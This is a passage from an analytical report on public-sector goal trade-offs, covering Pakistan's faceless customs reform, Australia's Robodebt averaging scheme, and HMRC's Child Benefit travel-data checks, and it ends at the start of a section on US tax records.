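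Pakistan's own machine learning model, the Import Risk Evaluation Engine, produced a pattern close to Grigoriou's. Merchant reports that in September 2025 the whole system marked 29,168 declarations red. The model picked 36 percent of them, and these brought in 86 percent of the money recovered in the red channel. On average, each declaration the model picked yielded about eleven times as much as each of the others. Merchant gives the model a hit rate of 79 percent but doesn't define a hit, and the figures cover a single month. Customs could not release all of the other 64 percent, because some were marked to enforce import restrictions. But if many were checked only for revenue, customs could drop those checks and lose little revenue.

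### Pakistan's faceless assessment

Pakistan's tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue (FBR), includes the customs service. In December 2024, the FBR launched Faceless Customs Assessment in Karachi to stop importers and customs officers from colluding. The reform hides the trader's identity from the assessing officer and assigns declarations to officers at random. It also abolished the groups of assessors who specialized in particular kinds of goods.

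Officers still assess the declarations in the system that Nukta's *Audit uncovers PKR38B loss in Pakistan’s faceless automated import clearance system* calls automated, and random assignment is not AI. FBR says "AI-enabled risk engines" support the process, but these belong to the separate risk system that recommends a channel. A new version of that risk system, RMS 2.0, began running in simulation on 1 September 2025, with live use planned after the test, so it cannot explain what happened to clearance times in the reform's first months.

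Officials and reviewers have published very different figures for those clearance times. Profit's *Faceless Customs System slashes clearance time to 18 hours* reported the first, which Customs gave soon after the launch. The Express Tribune published figures from an internal review that the FBR's chairman had ordered. APP, the state news agency, carried a third set in *Maritime Task Force reforms boost customs efficiency, trade facilitation*, and Ansari (2026) reported the latest in *fbr faceless customs assessment*.

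| Source of the figure | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Customs, soon after launch | 109 | 18 |
| Internal review, 2025 | 25.6 | 40.2 |
| FBR, July 2026 | 53 | 18 |
| FBR, October 2026 | 40.2 | 20.57 |

The "before" figures cannot all measure the same thing. The review's figure for November 2024, the last full month before the launch, is 25.6 hours, while customs' figure is 109 hours, more than four times as long. According to Hum Urdu's *FBR’s faceless system causing delays, revenue drop*, the review's figures cover only declarations without a physical examination, and goods that needed one took up to 87 hours. The 53-hour figure is from July 2026, when the prime minister set up a maritime task force, so the improvement since then also includes the effects of the task force's other reforms.

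The baseline in the October 2026 statement, 40.2 hours, matches the review's average for the months after the launch, so the FBR was measuring its progress from the reform's bad start. Compared with the 25.6 hours before the launch, 20.57 hours is an improvement of about 20 percent, if both figures use the same definition. By then the government had also introduced AI-assisted scanners and begun to extend working hours at the ports, so anonymity may explain little of the improvement.

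### Revenue and the audit

Officials have mostly cited total collections. Customs revenue rose by 61 billion rupees to 288 billion in December 2024, but the new system operated for only about half of that month. APP's *FCA system boosts Karachi ports revenue by 50%* compares July 2025 with July 2024. Totals like these also rise when the country imports more or tax rates go up.

The internal review used a narrower measure. Profit's *Internal review brands Pakistan's Faceless Customs Assessment system a failure* reports that "additional customs revenue", apparently what officers add to the tax importers declare, fell from 16 to 13 percent. Both sets of figures may be right, since total revenue can rise with imports even when officers add less. According to Business Recorder, the review, which covered July 2024 to April 2025, called the system "a complete failure to achieve objectives" and recommended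 halting its expansion.

Customs auditors separately examined 13,140 of the 149,086 declarations from the first three months and found problems in 2,530 of them, or 19 percent. The newspaper Dawn reported a loss of about 100 billion rupees, while Nukta put it at 38 billion. The items listed in Profit's *Faceless Customs system leads to Rs100 billion revenue loss in three months* support the lower figure. They include 5 billion rupees (roughly $18 million) in duty and tax that the auditors found importers had evaded, 2.4 billion in uncollected fines, and 30.4 billion in potential losses from cases that customs never opened.

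Red-channel declarations made up 76 percent of the audit sample but only 36 percent of Pakistan's import declarations that year, so the 19 percent figure cannot be generalized to all imports. The audit found that officers missed errors under the new system, but it covered only the months after the launch, so it cannot show whether they had missed fewer under the old one. FBR called the 100 billion figure a misinterpretation of a preliminary report and said that revenue had risen nearly 30 percent since the launch. A government press release, *Beneficiaries of Old System Malign Faceless Customs System* (Press Information Department, 2025), blamed the criticism on people who had profited from the old system.

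By July 2026, officials were at least separating some of the causes of revenue growth. They said tax collection on imports had grown by 14 percent, with six percentage points from higher volumes and eight from better enforcement and compliance. They also said revenue per declaration had risen 16 percent, from 6.8 to 7.7 million rupees, although that increase is about 13 percent.

### A trade-off or a failure on both goals

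The internal review found that clearance slowed and officers added less revenue. On that evidence, the reform failed on both goals in its first months, rather than advancing one at the other's expense. If the official figures for 2026 are roughly right, both have since improved, so they don't show a trade-off either.

The review attributed the delays mostly to lost knowledge. Officers asked for fewer documents, but they ordered more examinations and laboratory tests and referred more cases to their superiors. One would expect this of officers who handle unfamiliar goods and cannot see who is importing them. Ordering an examination protects the officer from blame, and the importer pays for the wait. The review noted that Pakistan had tried both hidden identities and generalist assessors about 20 years earlier and abandoned them for similar reasons.

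On revenue, the review concluded that either the system had not stopped collusion or collusion had never cost much. Another possibility is that the system stopped some collusion but mistakes by generalists cancelled out the gain. In that case, customs could keep the anonymity and bring back the specialists. Mufti (2026), in *کسٹمزکے گروپ لیس اسیسمنٹ ماڈل کے آزادانہ جائزے کا مطالبہ*, reports that the customs council of Pakistan's main trade federation asked for an independent review of the decision to abolish the specialist groups. Its chairman supported faceless assessment but pointed out that India had introduced it while strengthening its own specialist groups.

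Trade and revenue conflict more directly over how many containers customs scans or opens. In September 2026 the minister for maritime affairs met textile exporters, who had complained about delays at the ports. He told customs to find out why scanning took so long (The Express Tribune, *Directives issued to address delay in goods clearance*, 2026). In October the FBR refused to reverse the transfer of its assessment unit from Karachi to Islamabad. It said the textile mills' figures came mostly from the system's early months, and asked for specific cases it could check.

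### Release time as a second target

If customs has to report how long goods wait as well as how much it collects, it can no longer improve one result at the expense of the other without the harm showing in its reports. The intergovernmental World Customs Organization has a standard method for measuring how long it takes to release cargo, called the Time Release Study. Duhaut recommends supplementing these occasional surveys with the times already stored in customs databases, so that agencies can check more often. She would also exclude the time importers take to pay, since customs does not control it.

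Pakistan now has such a target. The FBR wants to cut the average from 20.57 hours to 12 within one to two years. But an average can improve without helping the people who wait longest. Suppose the current figure includes the green channel, 46 percent of declarations still go through it, and these clear almost at once. The others then take about 38 hours on average. Customs could reach its target by raising the green share to about 68 percent, without speeding up any inspections. That would help many importers, but not a textile mill whose container is waiting for a scanner. The FBR also reports that 83 percent of consignments clear within 48 hours, and a target for the remaining 17 percent would help that mill more directly.

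## Robodebt: welfare savings against legality and the tribunals

An unlawful debt looks like a saving in the accounts of the department that raises it. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, using a calculation that the law did not permit. It abandoned the scheme about five years after its own lawyers first questioned the method.

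Three agencies took part. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and recovered overpayments through Centrelink. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. The tax office supplied data on people's earnings.

### How the averaging rule worked

Recipients told DHS what they earned each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each person over a year or part of one. DHS's software compared the two records and, where they disagreed, asked the recipient to explain online. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the discrepancy, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised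 a debt for the difference.

This was data matching followed by a fixed rule. It involved no machine learning, and anyone with a calculator could have reproduced the average.

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, so the software treats her as earning A$800 in all 26 fortnights. Someone earning A$800 would be entitled to only A$150, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It raises a debt of A$4,550, to which DHS can add a 10 percent penalty, even though she owes nothing.

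Suppose a man earns A$800 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefits in the last 13, and reports no earnings. His employer also reports A$20,800, but he does owe A$4,550. No calculation that uses only annual totals can distinguish these two people, because they differ in their fortnightly pay, which their payslips show.

DHS used to ask for those payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), from a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, describes how DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years but treated a mismatch as a reason to look at a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact pay details. They used averages only in limited circumstances, often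 after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their earnings.

Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work themselves. DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. It sent many letters to old addresses, and its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

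In September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers used to review that many files in a year. As in the threshold model, the cost of staff time had limited the number of interventions, and software removed that limit.

### How the legal advice dropped out of the proposal

The government elected in 2013 had promised to control the budget and reduce debt. In January 2015 its new minister for social services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". DHS staff designed Robodebt in this political climate. The government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

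DHS had described the idea to DSS in late 2014, and DSS had asked its in-house lawyers for advice. They said averaging might not be consistent with the Social Security Act, which based benefits on what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight. DSS's policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 DHS passed on the warning in a briefing to both departments' ministers and said the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

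By 3 March, 11 days later, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging or the legal risk. It said no legislation was needed and that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

The rest of the plan had hardly changed, with 866,857 reviews still planned and expected gross savings down only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed the plan no longer used averaging. New legislation would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years before, and Holmes thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

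The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) partly explains why DSS let the proposal through after raising the right objection at the right time. It found that Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for payment integrity, intentionally misled DSS officers while the two departments were preparing the proposal. If that is right, DSS stopped objecting because it believed DHS had given way, and Cabinet, which had authority over both departments, never heard about the dispute.

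Morrison's part is harder to judge. The Royal Commission found that he knew the scheme relied on averaging and knew of DSS's advice, and that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the need for legislation had vanished. The anti-corruption commission found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that it had also cleared him of misleading Cabinet. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, he added that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. They usually must, since no minister can check everything, but Morrison had signed a document a few weeks earlier that said the opposite, and he could easily have asked about the change. Failing to ask is not necessarily corrupt, so the two inquiries' conclusions conflict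 less than he suggests.

### Costs outside the savings estimate

DHS's savings estimate covered the debts it expected to recover, but much of the burden outside the agency fell on recipients. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, wrote that the system had left recipients to establish complicated facts and enter the data themselves, work that DHS used to do (The Guardian, *Centrelink debt scandal*, 2017). People who could not find their payslips often paid money they did not owe. DHS took repayments out of current benefits and tax refunds, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

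Families received demands for thousands of dollars just before Christmas 2016, and newspapers soon reported the suicide of a young man who had received one. In the Federal Court judgment on compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) noted many documented deaths connected to these debts.

The scheme also created work for other public bodies. Tribunal members heard the appeals, and lawyers at legal aid commissions and community legal centres helped people bring them. The Royal Commission recommended that the government take the lawyers' work into account when it next reviewed legal aid funding. The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an official answer to the Parliament of Australia.

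DHS bore some of the costs itself. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it paid the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help repair the process. DHS had also overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, so in the threshold model it had set both p and g too high. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each of the years being reopened, and those files had probably yielded most of the money. The scheme was never going to reach its savings target, and nobody knows how many of the debts it recovered were too small to cover the cost of recovering them.

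### Why tribunal decisions did not stop the scheme

Anyone who received a debt notice could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt, and he made four more such rulings that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases, some from as early as 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances, but Holmes found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law.

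When the tribunal ruled against it, DHS looked for other evidence of that person's income but kept averaging income in other cases. It could do this because each ruling settled only one case. DSS's secretary was legally required to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but DHS was supposed to pass on those that raised significant legal questions, and for a long time it did not. DHS also never appealed, which would have made the case and the reasoning public. The tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the decisions.

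Officials may not have known the reasoning. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of DHS's appeals branch had read neither the key ruling nor the 2014 legal advice. She told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person, although the staff had other work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes Holmes's observation that neither department had a system for picking out the decisions that mattered.

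But ignorance explains less of what happened after mid-2018. By then Carney's appointment to the tribunal had lapsed, and he had published an article calling the scheme a legal and moral injustice. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the government had let the appointment lapse to prevent scrutiny. The article and another adverse ruling led DSS to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalized and did not act on it.

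In 2019 a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court. The government's lawyers told DHS in March that averaging could not prove her debt. DHS recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend the method and obtain a ruling on whether it was lawful. But it also took steps to get an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser.

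A department can drop the debt of everyone who objects and still collect from everyone else. The Royal Commission counted 545 decisions, about one for every 800 people with a Robodebt. Appealing took confidence and some understanding of how DHS had calculated the debt, which its notices did not explain.

### How officials handled the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman could look at the whole scheme instead of one debt at a time. In January 2017 he opened an investigation that examined, among other things, whether averaging was lawful.

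DSS first gave the Ombudsman a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who wrote that DHS could use averages "as a last resort" if a recipient had not provided information when given the chance, but cited no legislation or case law. The Ombudsman then asked for any earlier advice. Senior DSS officers handed over the 2014 advice and said that DHS had since changed its process to let recipients correct the figures, which made legislation unnecessary. This was untrue, because the original proposal had already included that opportunity. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation.

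Although DHS had misled DSS two years earlier, DSS officials were now defending the scheme that their own lawyers had questioned. Their minister was publicly committed to it, and acknowledging that it was unlawful would have meant admitting that DSS had let it through. A department that is supposed to object to another's project may well stop objecting once it shares the blame.

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published his report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), in April. He criticized the system's usability and transparency and DHS's planning and testing. But he did not question whether averaging was lawful, and he concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected law and policy. The Royal Commission attributed this partly to the deception and partly to the Ombudsman's own choice, since the Commission found DSS's explanation unconvincing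 on its face. DHS employees had also contributed a good deal to the Ombudsman's report.

For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Ombudsman's office raised the question again in 2018, but DHS persuaded it to leave the issue out of its 2019 follow-up report.

### The end of the scheme and its cost

The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled a second Federal Court case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and the court issued a declaration to the same effect. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts on averaged data alone. Recipients began a class action that day. The government announced refunds in 2020, after the Solicitor-General told it that it was bound to lose on one of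 the main claims. It settled the class action that November, and the court approved the settlement in 2021.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two recipients used them in 2024 to challenge the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Harming people in this way is misfeasance in public office, which is much harder to prove than a mistake. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026 and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". He thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 on, when the problems were already apparent.

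| | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | about 433,000 | at least A$1.763 billion |
| Money recovered from them | about 381,000 | about A$751 million |
| First settlement, approved 2021 | | about A$112 million |
| Further settlement, approved 2026 | about 116,000 registered | up to A$548.5 million |

Recipients who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence, or ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The last payments should go out by July 2028.

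Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The figure matches the sum of all the asserted debts and both settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never received. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion. Since the refunds only returned what DHS had taken, the government's lasting loss is up to A$660 million in settlements, plus the cost of running the scheme and the inquiries.

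No official has been prosecuted as a result of the anti-corruption inquiry. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

### What a lawful version would have required

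The officials' best defense is that recovering overpayments is a lawful duty. Parliament ties benefits to income, and a department that ignores overpayments treats people who report their earnings correctly worse than those who do not. Some people with Robodebts did owe money, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose debts, once DHS had recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered from them. DHS also argued that it averaged income only after recipients had a chance to correct the figures, and Morrison points out that averaging was a longstanding practice.

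Neither argument makes up for the missing evidence. A person's failure to answer a letter does not show that they earned A$800 a fortnight, and DHS knew from its pilots that most people would not answer. Under its earlier practice, an officer looked at the file and the recipient often accepted the average.

According to the Solicitor-General's advice, DHS could have relied on an average if it had other evidence that the person's pay was steady and that the period of work exactly matched the one the employer had declared. For everyone else, it needed payslips, bank records or details from the employer, which it had legal powers to demand. To charge the 10 percent penalty, it also needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

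In a lawful scheme, software could still have picked the files and drafted the requests, but at the old rate of 20,000 a year, officers would have needed 43 years to complete 866,857 reviews. Such a scheme would have started with the largest likely debts and stopped once a typical debt no longer covered the cost of establishing it, so it would have saved far less than A$1.7 billion. The government could instead have asked parliament to legalize averaging and defended it there, but most of the promised saving came from averaging without parliament's approval.

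The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals include any relevant legal advice, that the tribunal publish significant first-level decisions, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman by March 2026.

Officials still sometimes prefer their own reading of the law to the tribunal's. In August 2024 the tribunal decided a case that cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating another group of debts, involving a related practice called income apportionment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that two months later DSS announced, this time publicly, that it would review those debts using its own interpretation rather than the tribunal's.

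## Child Benefit checks in the UK: fraud control against family support

Robodebt involved three agencies, but a single department can also pursue one of its goals at the expense of another. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, both pays Child Benefit and looks for people who claim it wrongly. Between August and October 2025 it stopped payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of them, or three in five, were entitled to the money.

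Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and a family with two children receives £44.95 a week in 2026–27. Claimants must normally live in the UK and tell HMRC if they leave. HMRC may otherwise hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports that HMRC lost about £270 million to fraud and error in Child Benefit in 2024–25, or 2 percent of what it paid. Unreported moves abroad were among the most common causes.

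### How the match worked

HMRC sends the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, a list of claimants with their addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compares the list with passenger details from airlines and returns the claimants who seem to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Eight weeks abroad is normally enough to end a claim (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*), so the 12-week threshold leaves some margin.

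In 2025, HMRC staff removed a few kinds of case, such as claimants who had died and government employees posted abroad. For each remaining case they took up, they stopped payments and sent a letter asking the claimant to prove they lived in the UK. Claimants who did not reply within a month lost the benefit.

Like Robodebt, the system used data matching and a fixed rule, not machine learning. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But their early checks had removed only 5 percent of the matches, so most of the human judgment came after families had lost the money.

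### Why travel records mislead

Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the records show who intended to travel. The UK does not collect border data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its border data on people arriving. The only evidence of a long absence available for the match was therefore a flight out with no flight back.

The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. They never left, but the records made it look as if they had emigrated. Other families flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, so the data match, which covered only flights, missed their return.

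The records were least reliable in Northern Ireland. British and Irish citizens can move freely between the UK and Ireland, and Dublin Airport is convenient for much of Northern Ireland. A family could fly out of Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home, so the Home Office would have a record of their departure but not of their return. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that, by the final count, HMRC had opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and 744 of these claimants, or 90 percent, were eligible.

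HMRC had not noticed the problem in its 2024 pilot. At a hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), HMRC official Jonathan Athow said the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal it. If close to nine in ten of these claimants were eligible, 140 cases would have been enough, but only if HMRC had counted them separately.

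### From the pilot to the rollout

The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the data sharing, requires a pilot. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and received 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then looked for each matched claimant in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn, and dropped the case if they found continuing employment in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries on the remaining 3,656 and judged 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit checks.

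In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC stopped payments before the claimant could reply, but three other things changed. HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end. It replaced a 14-question form with a 73-question one for anyone whose recorded journey was to the European Economic Area, probably the majority. The Home Office's search also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this last change and found out about it only after the rollout had begun.

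The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing payroll check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because both columns include the cases that payroll checks removed. HMRC says the figure fell because, once complaints began, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to confirm. The longer search may also have contributed. A parent who spent four months abroad in 2021 before coming home would appear in a five-year search but not in a 12-month one, and some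 of the flagged parents had been away before the child was born.

Moving the check determined when people lost money. In the pilot, HMRC did not contact claimants with a clear record of UK employment, but in the rollout it stopped payments to 5,327 such claimants and restored them later. The National Audit Office said in a press release that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning, which seems to exclude this group. Including them, the total in April was 14,156.

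Even the 38 percent figure is somewhat uncertain, because a claimant who never answers counts as ineligible. The Detail reports that about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. In the rollout, the number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered cases.

### Staffing and the payroll check

Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had moved the payroll check to streamline the operation as it grew. The National Audit Office heard, more specifically, that HMRC had decided the check was too complicated for its temporary staff. HMRC had planned to use staff with compliance experience from tax credits, a benefit that closed in April 2025, but they were not available in time. The check takes some judgment because, for example, a payment may be a pension rather than a wage, and a company director can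 be on a UK payroll while living elsewhere.

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed what the change would do to claimants. When HMRC restored a simpler version of the check in October, it trained the same temporary staff to do it, and they had finished by mid-November. HMRC could presumably have done this before the rollout.

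Dropping the check lowered c in the threshold model for HMRC and moved the work to families. They had to find bank statements, travel tickets and letters from schools and doctors to prove what HMRC could often have seen in its own payroll records.

### Why HMRC did not have to tell the approval board

Two bodies outside HMRC might have objected. The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not establish where somebody lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. The Debt and Fraud Information Sharing Review Board, which the Cabinet Office and the Treasury co-chair, reviews whether data sharing under the Digital Economy Act is lawful, necessary and proportionate, but leaves each department to decide what it does with the data afterwards.

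During the pilot, HMRC had to tell the board about changes, including any that might affect who received a letter or lost a payment. The pilot ended in December 2024, and neither the board's approval nor the agreement with the Home Office required HMRC to report later changes to its process. HMRC dropped the upfront check in May 2025, asked the board in June to approve permanent use of the data, and received final approval in July. The board therefore relied on a 61 percent success rate from a process that HMRC had already decided to change.

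HMRC considered the payroll check outside the board's remit because it took place after the data had been shared. This is a fair reading of the rules, but whether sharing is proportionate depends partly on how many innocent people it will affect, and the check helped determine that number. The longer search did concern the shared data, but the existing agreement allowed it. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout. It has since begun asking departments to declare any such changes once a year.

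### Two goals and one set of measures

HMRC has a duty to reduce fraud and error, and its Customer Charter promises to make things simple for the public. Nobody outside the department was required to defend families' interests against the fraud team. HMRC's own Customer Experience Directorate had specialists who could have done so, but the team running the checks did not consult them about the letters.

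The team counted suspected and confirmed cases and measured the losses prevented, but it had no direct measure or target for how the checks affected claimants. The Digital Economy Act register's entry for the data sharing, *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025), lists only two benefits: identifying fraud and reducing losses. HMRC had considered the effect on eligible claimants beforehand, but it predicted a "small additional administrational burden" and thought this better than regularly asking every family to reconfirm its claim. The department worked harder on the goal it measured, as Biber's account of the Forest Service would suggest.

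The share of cases confirmed as ineligible does reflect false positives, but it came too late to restrain the checks. Eligible families tend to reply quickly, while HMRC has to wait before it can rule against those who don't. According to Marks, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8 percent in December 2025 to 41 percent in February 2026. In January he had told MPs that HMRC had already confirmed 71 percent of the claimants as eligible, but he later revised the figure to about 60 percent.

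Telephone calls were an earlier sign of trouble, rising from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 1,131 two weeks later. Calls per open enquiry more than tripled. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, and realized only in mid-October that something was wrong. It opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

By February 2026 HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible families had waited on average for payments to resume, or how many had received the 73-question form. It pointed instead to few complaints and little compensation. But the complaint figures covered all Child Benefit compliance checks, and HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, about £63 each.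 A parent who lost a month's money and then got it back may well not have bothered to claim.

### The case for the checks

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the year, mainly because it opened fewer enquiries than planned. The saving is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or nearly three years of payments to a family with two children, so HMRC must be counting well over a year of payments per claim. Based on the pilot, it had projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every pound spent, compared with the £3 minimum the government usually expects.

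Even the flawed rollout may have left the government and the public better off overall, because the outside cost would have to exceed roughly £4,200 for each eligible claimant to cancel these savings. But HMRC could have kept most of the savings and avoided most of the harm. Paying 9,300 ineligible families for one more month while waiting for their replies would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3 percent of the estimated savings, if each family had two children.

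HMRC also corrected its mistakes much faster than the Australian departments did. Within two to four weeks of noticing the problems, it restored a payroll check, set up a dedicated telephone team, apologized and gave people four more weeks to reply. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. Having both goals in one department probably helped, because Marks was responsible for both and did not have to persuade another agency. He was also under pressure from journalists and the Treasury Committee. The committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the page for a second parliamentary inquiry, held by the Public Accounts Committee.

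None of these critics wanted HMRC to stop looking for fraud. The Treasury Committee's chair told Marks that its members had no problem with HMRC looking for it. Gareth Davies, the auditor general, said HMRC "should not be discouraged from pursuing innovative ways to reduce fraud and error". His office recommended that HMRC measure claimants' experience alongside the results of its checks, and reassess the risks whenever it cannot get the staff it planned for.

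### The relaunch

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments, and another month before making a final decision. Staff check the payroll system first. The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its travel data, and HMRC excludes from the checks Northern Ireland claimants who traveled to Ireland and parents whose child was born after the absence. The initial form has 15 questions, and families can send evidence online. A payroll check still cannot help parents who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up most of the cases, The Detail reports.

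HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 from the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100, so the weekly number must have risen well above 100. It had closed about 650, and almost half of the claimants in those cases were ineligible. That is better than the first rollout's 39 percent, but the early figures from that rollout were a poor guide to the final ones.

In September Marks wrote that the checks had become a routine operation and that HMRC would carry out all of the National Audit Office's recommendations. His letter reported the ineligible share and the money saved, but not how long eligible families wait for a decision. He expected the savings to fall short of the original forecast of about £350 million. To recover some of the difference, HMRC is talking to the Home Office about searching further back in time. HMRC says it will exclude absences that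 ended before the claim began, and will not investigate anyone twice over the same journey. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Universal Credit, is considering whether to use the travel records for its own benefits.

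## US tax records used for immigration enforcement

HMRC used border records to decide which families might lose a benefit. In the United States, the IRS instead gave tax records to immigration enforcement, which may have changed the behavior of many people whose records were never shared.

The IRS relies on people to report their own income and give their real addresses. It estimates that a 1 percent fall in voluntary compliance would cost $46 billion, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes*. ICE has to find the people it wants to arrest. Wang writes in a commentary on the deal that an ICE official told Politico Pro tax data would help agents confirm addresses, which they often do by hand.

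### Taxpayers without Social Security numbers

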